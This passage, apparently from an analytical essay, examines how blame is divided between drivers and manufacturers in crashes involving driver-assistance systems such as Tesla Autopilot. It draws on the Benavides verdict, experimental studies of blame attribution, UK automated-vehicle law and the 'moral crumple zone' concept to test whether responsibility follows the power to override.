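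These arguments are fairly convincing about the accelerator, because a driver who presses it may be escaping danger, and a car that routinely ignored it would remove the override that the UN rules require. They are less convincing about the three months before the crash. The plaintiffs' own expert accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the final five seconds. But Tesla was better placed to notice 23 strikeouts and lock Autopilot for a week, and could have done so for every driver with the same habit. Cadillac's Super Cruise already worked only on the roads it was designed for. Tesla objected that no car in 2019 had all the features the experts wanted, but a manufacturer can fail to take one reasonable precaution even if no other manufacturer has taken all of them.

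It is harder to know whether one more precaution would have saved Benavides. Drivers without Autopilot have also run that stop sign, and Cummings accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car.

Each side also predicts how manufacturers will respond to liability. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the appeals court that liability encourages safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). A manufacturer that has to pay for both false braking and missed braking has a reason to improve its sensors, but also a reason to leave out features that it can't yet make reliable. Florida legislators considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems, but it died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek.

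### How people divide the blame

Juries decide many of these cases in America, so it matters how ordinary people judge a crash in which a human and a machine shared control. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. People recruited online read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each was to blame and how far each had caused the death.

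In the wrong interventions, the second driver caused the death by overriding a main driver that was doing the right thing. Participants mainly blamed whichever driver had intervened, human or machine. In the missed interventions, the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it, and participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards manufacturers when a driver had also made a mistake, and that regulators might have to set safety standards themselves.

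The descriptions told participants exactly who had made a mistake, which a real jury often has to work out for itself. *Benavides* only partly fits the prediction. The jury put twice as much fault on the driver as on Tesla, but its award of $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla was not lenient.

Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, tested whether people blame a driver less when automation has made the driver less able to react. Participants recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. This suggests that jurors may also blame a driver whose override came too late to help.

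Other studies have found that people blame machines more. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes in comparable situations. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human had. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Awad and colleagues. People may be stricter with a machine that fails alone but blame the human more when both fail, perhaps because they expect a person to have known better.

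### Does responsibility follow the power to override?

One simple moral principle is that whoever could override the system is responsible for the outcome. This would decide all four cases, making the driver responsible for everything except a false intervention that the driver could not override. The principle has some appeal, since people are normally held responsible for what they can control. It would also give drivers a reason to pay attention and manufacturers a reason to be careful about removing an override.

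The law on automated cars already separates the power to override from responsibility for the driving. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed a "user-in-charge", who could take over the controls but would not be a driver while the car drove itself. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, this person has no duty to supervise the car while it drives itself and is immune from many driving offences.

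The driver of an assisted car does have that duty, but the principle still fails if the driver has too little time to react. Even a driver whose hands are on the wheel can stop a sharp, mistaken swerve only in theory.

It also fails if the driver does not realise that the car is acting by itself, or that pressing a pedal would stop it. It can also fail if the driver overrides more than intended, for example by pressing the accelerator to go a little faster without knowing that this stops cruise control from braking. The manufacturer can explain this in the manual, but American courts have disagreed about what follows when nobody reads it. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs in *Benavides* argued that the warnings were inadequate partly because they were hard to find.

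Ignorance is a weaker excuse when the driver caused it. McGee was looking for his phone, so he didn't know that the road was ending. He may have sincerely believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle, but he knew that he was responsible for stopping at stop signs. He deserves a good deal of blame even if Tesla does too, because moral blame, unlike compensation, doesn't have to add up to 100%.

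A manufacturer might also provide an override mainly so that it can blame the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little real control over an automated system can take the blame for its failures, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The manufacturer's own tests can reveal such an override. If only two of 20 unprepared drivers override false braking in time, the manufacturer knows that the override doesn't give most people control. Even when it classes a hazard as one that 90% of drivers can handle, it has accepted that up to one ordinary driver in ten will fail, so it can't fairly call a driver who fails unusually careless.

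The principle's defenders can reply that drivers get the last word because they may see what the sensors miss, so a driver who chooses to override the system should answer for doing it badly. This is a good argument for holding drivers responsible for overrides that they chose, but it doesn't apply to a driver who froze or never noticed that the car was acting. It also gives grounds for excusing some drivers whose overrides end badly. A driver who swerves because a tanker ahead has stopped, and hits a car that nobody could have seen, may still have made the right decision given what they knew.

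The system can detect a vehicle in the blind spot better than the driver can. A driver who feels only a stiff wheel may reasonably take it for another false alarm and steer against it. If the car also shows the driver the other vehicle in time to react, a driver who still steers into it has much less of an excuse. The designer decides what the driver can see and feel before overriding, and so affects how much blame the driver can fairly bear.
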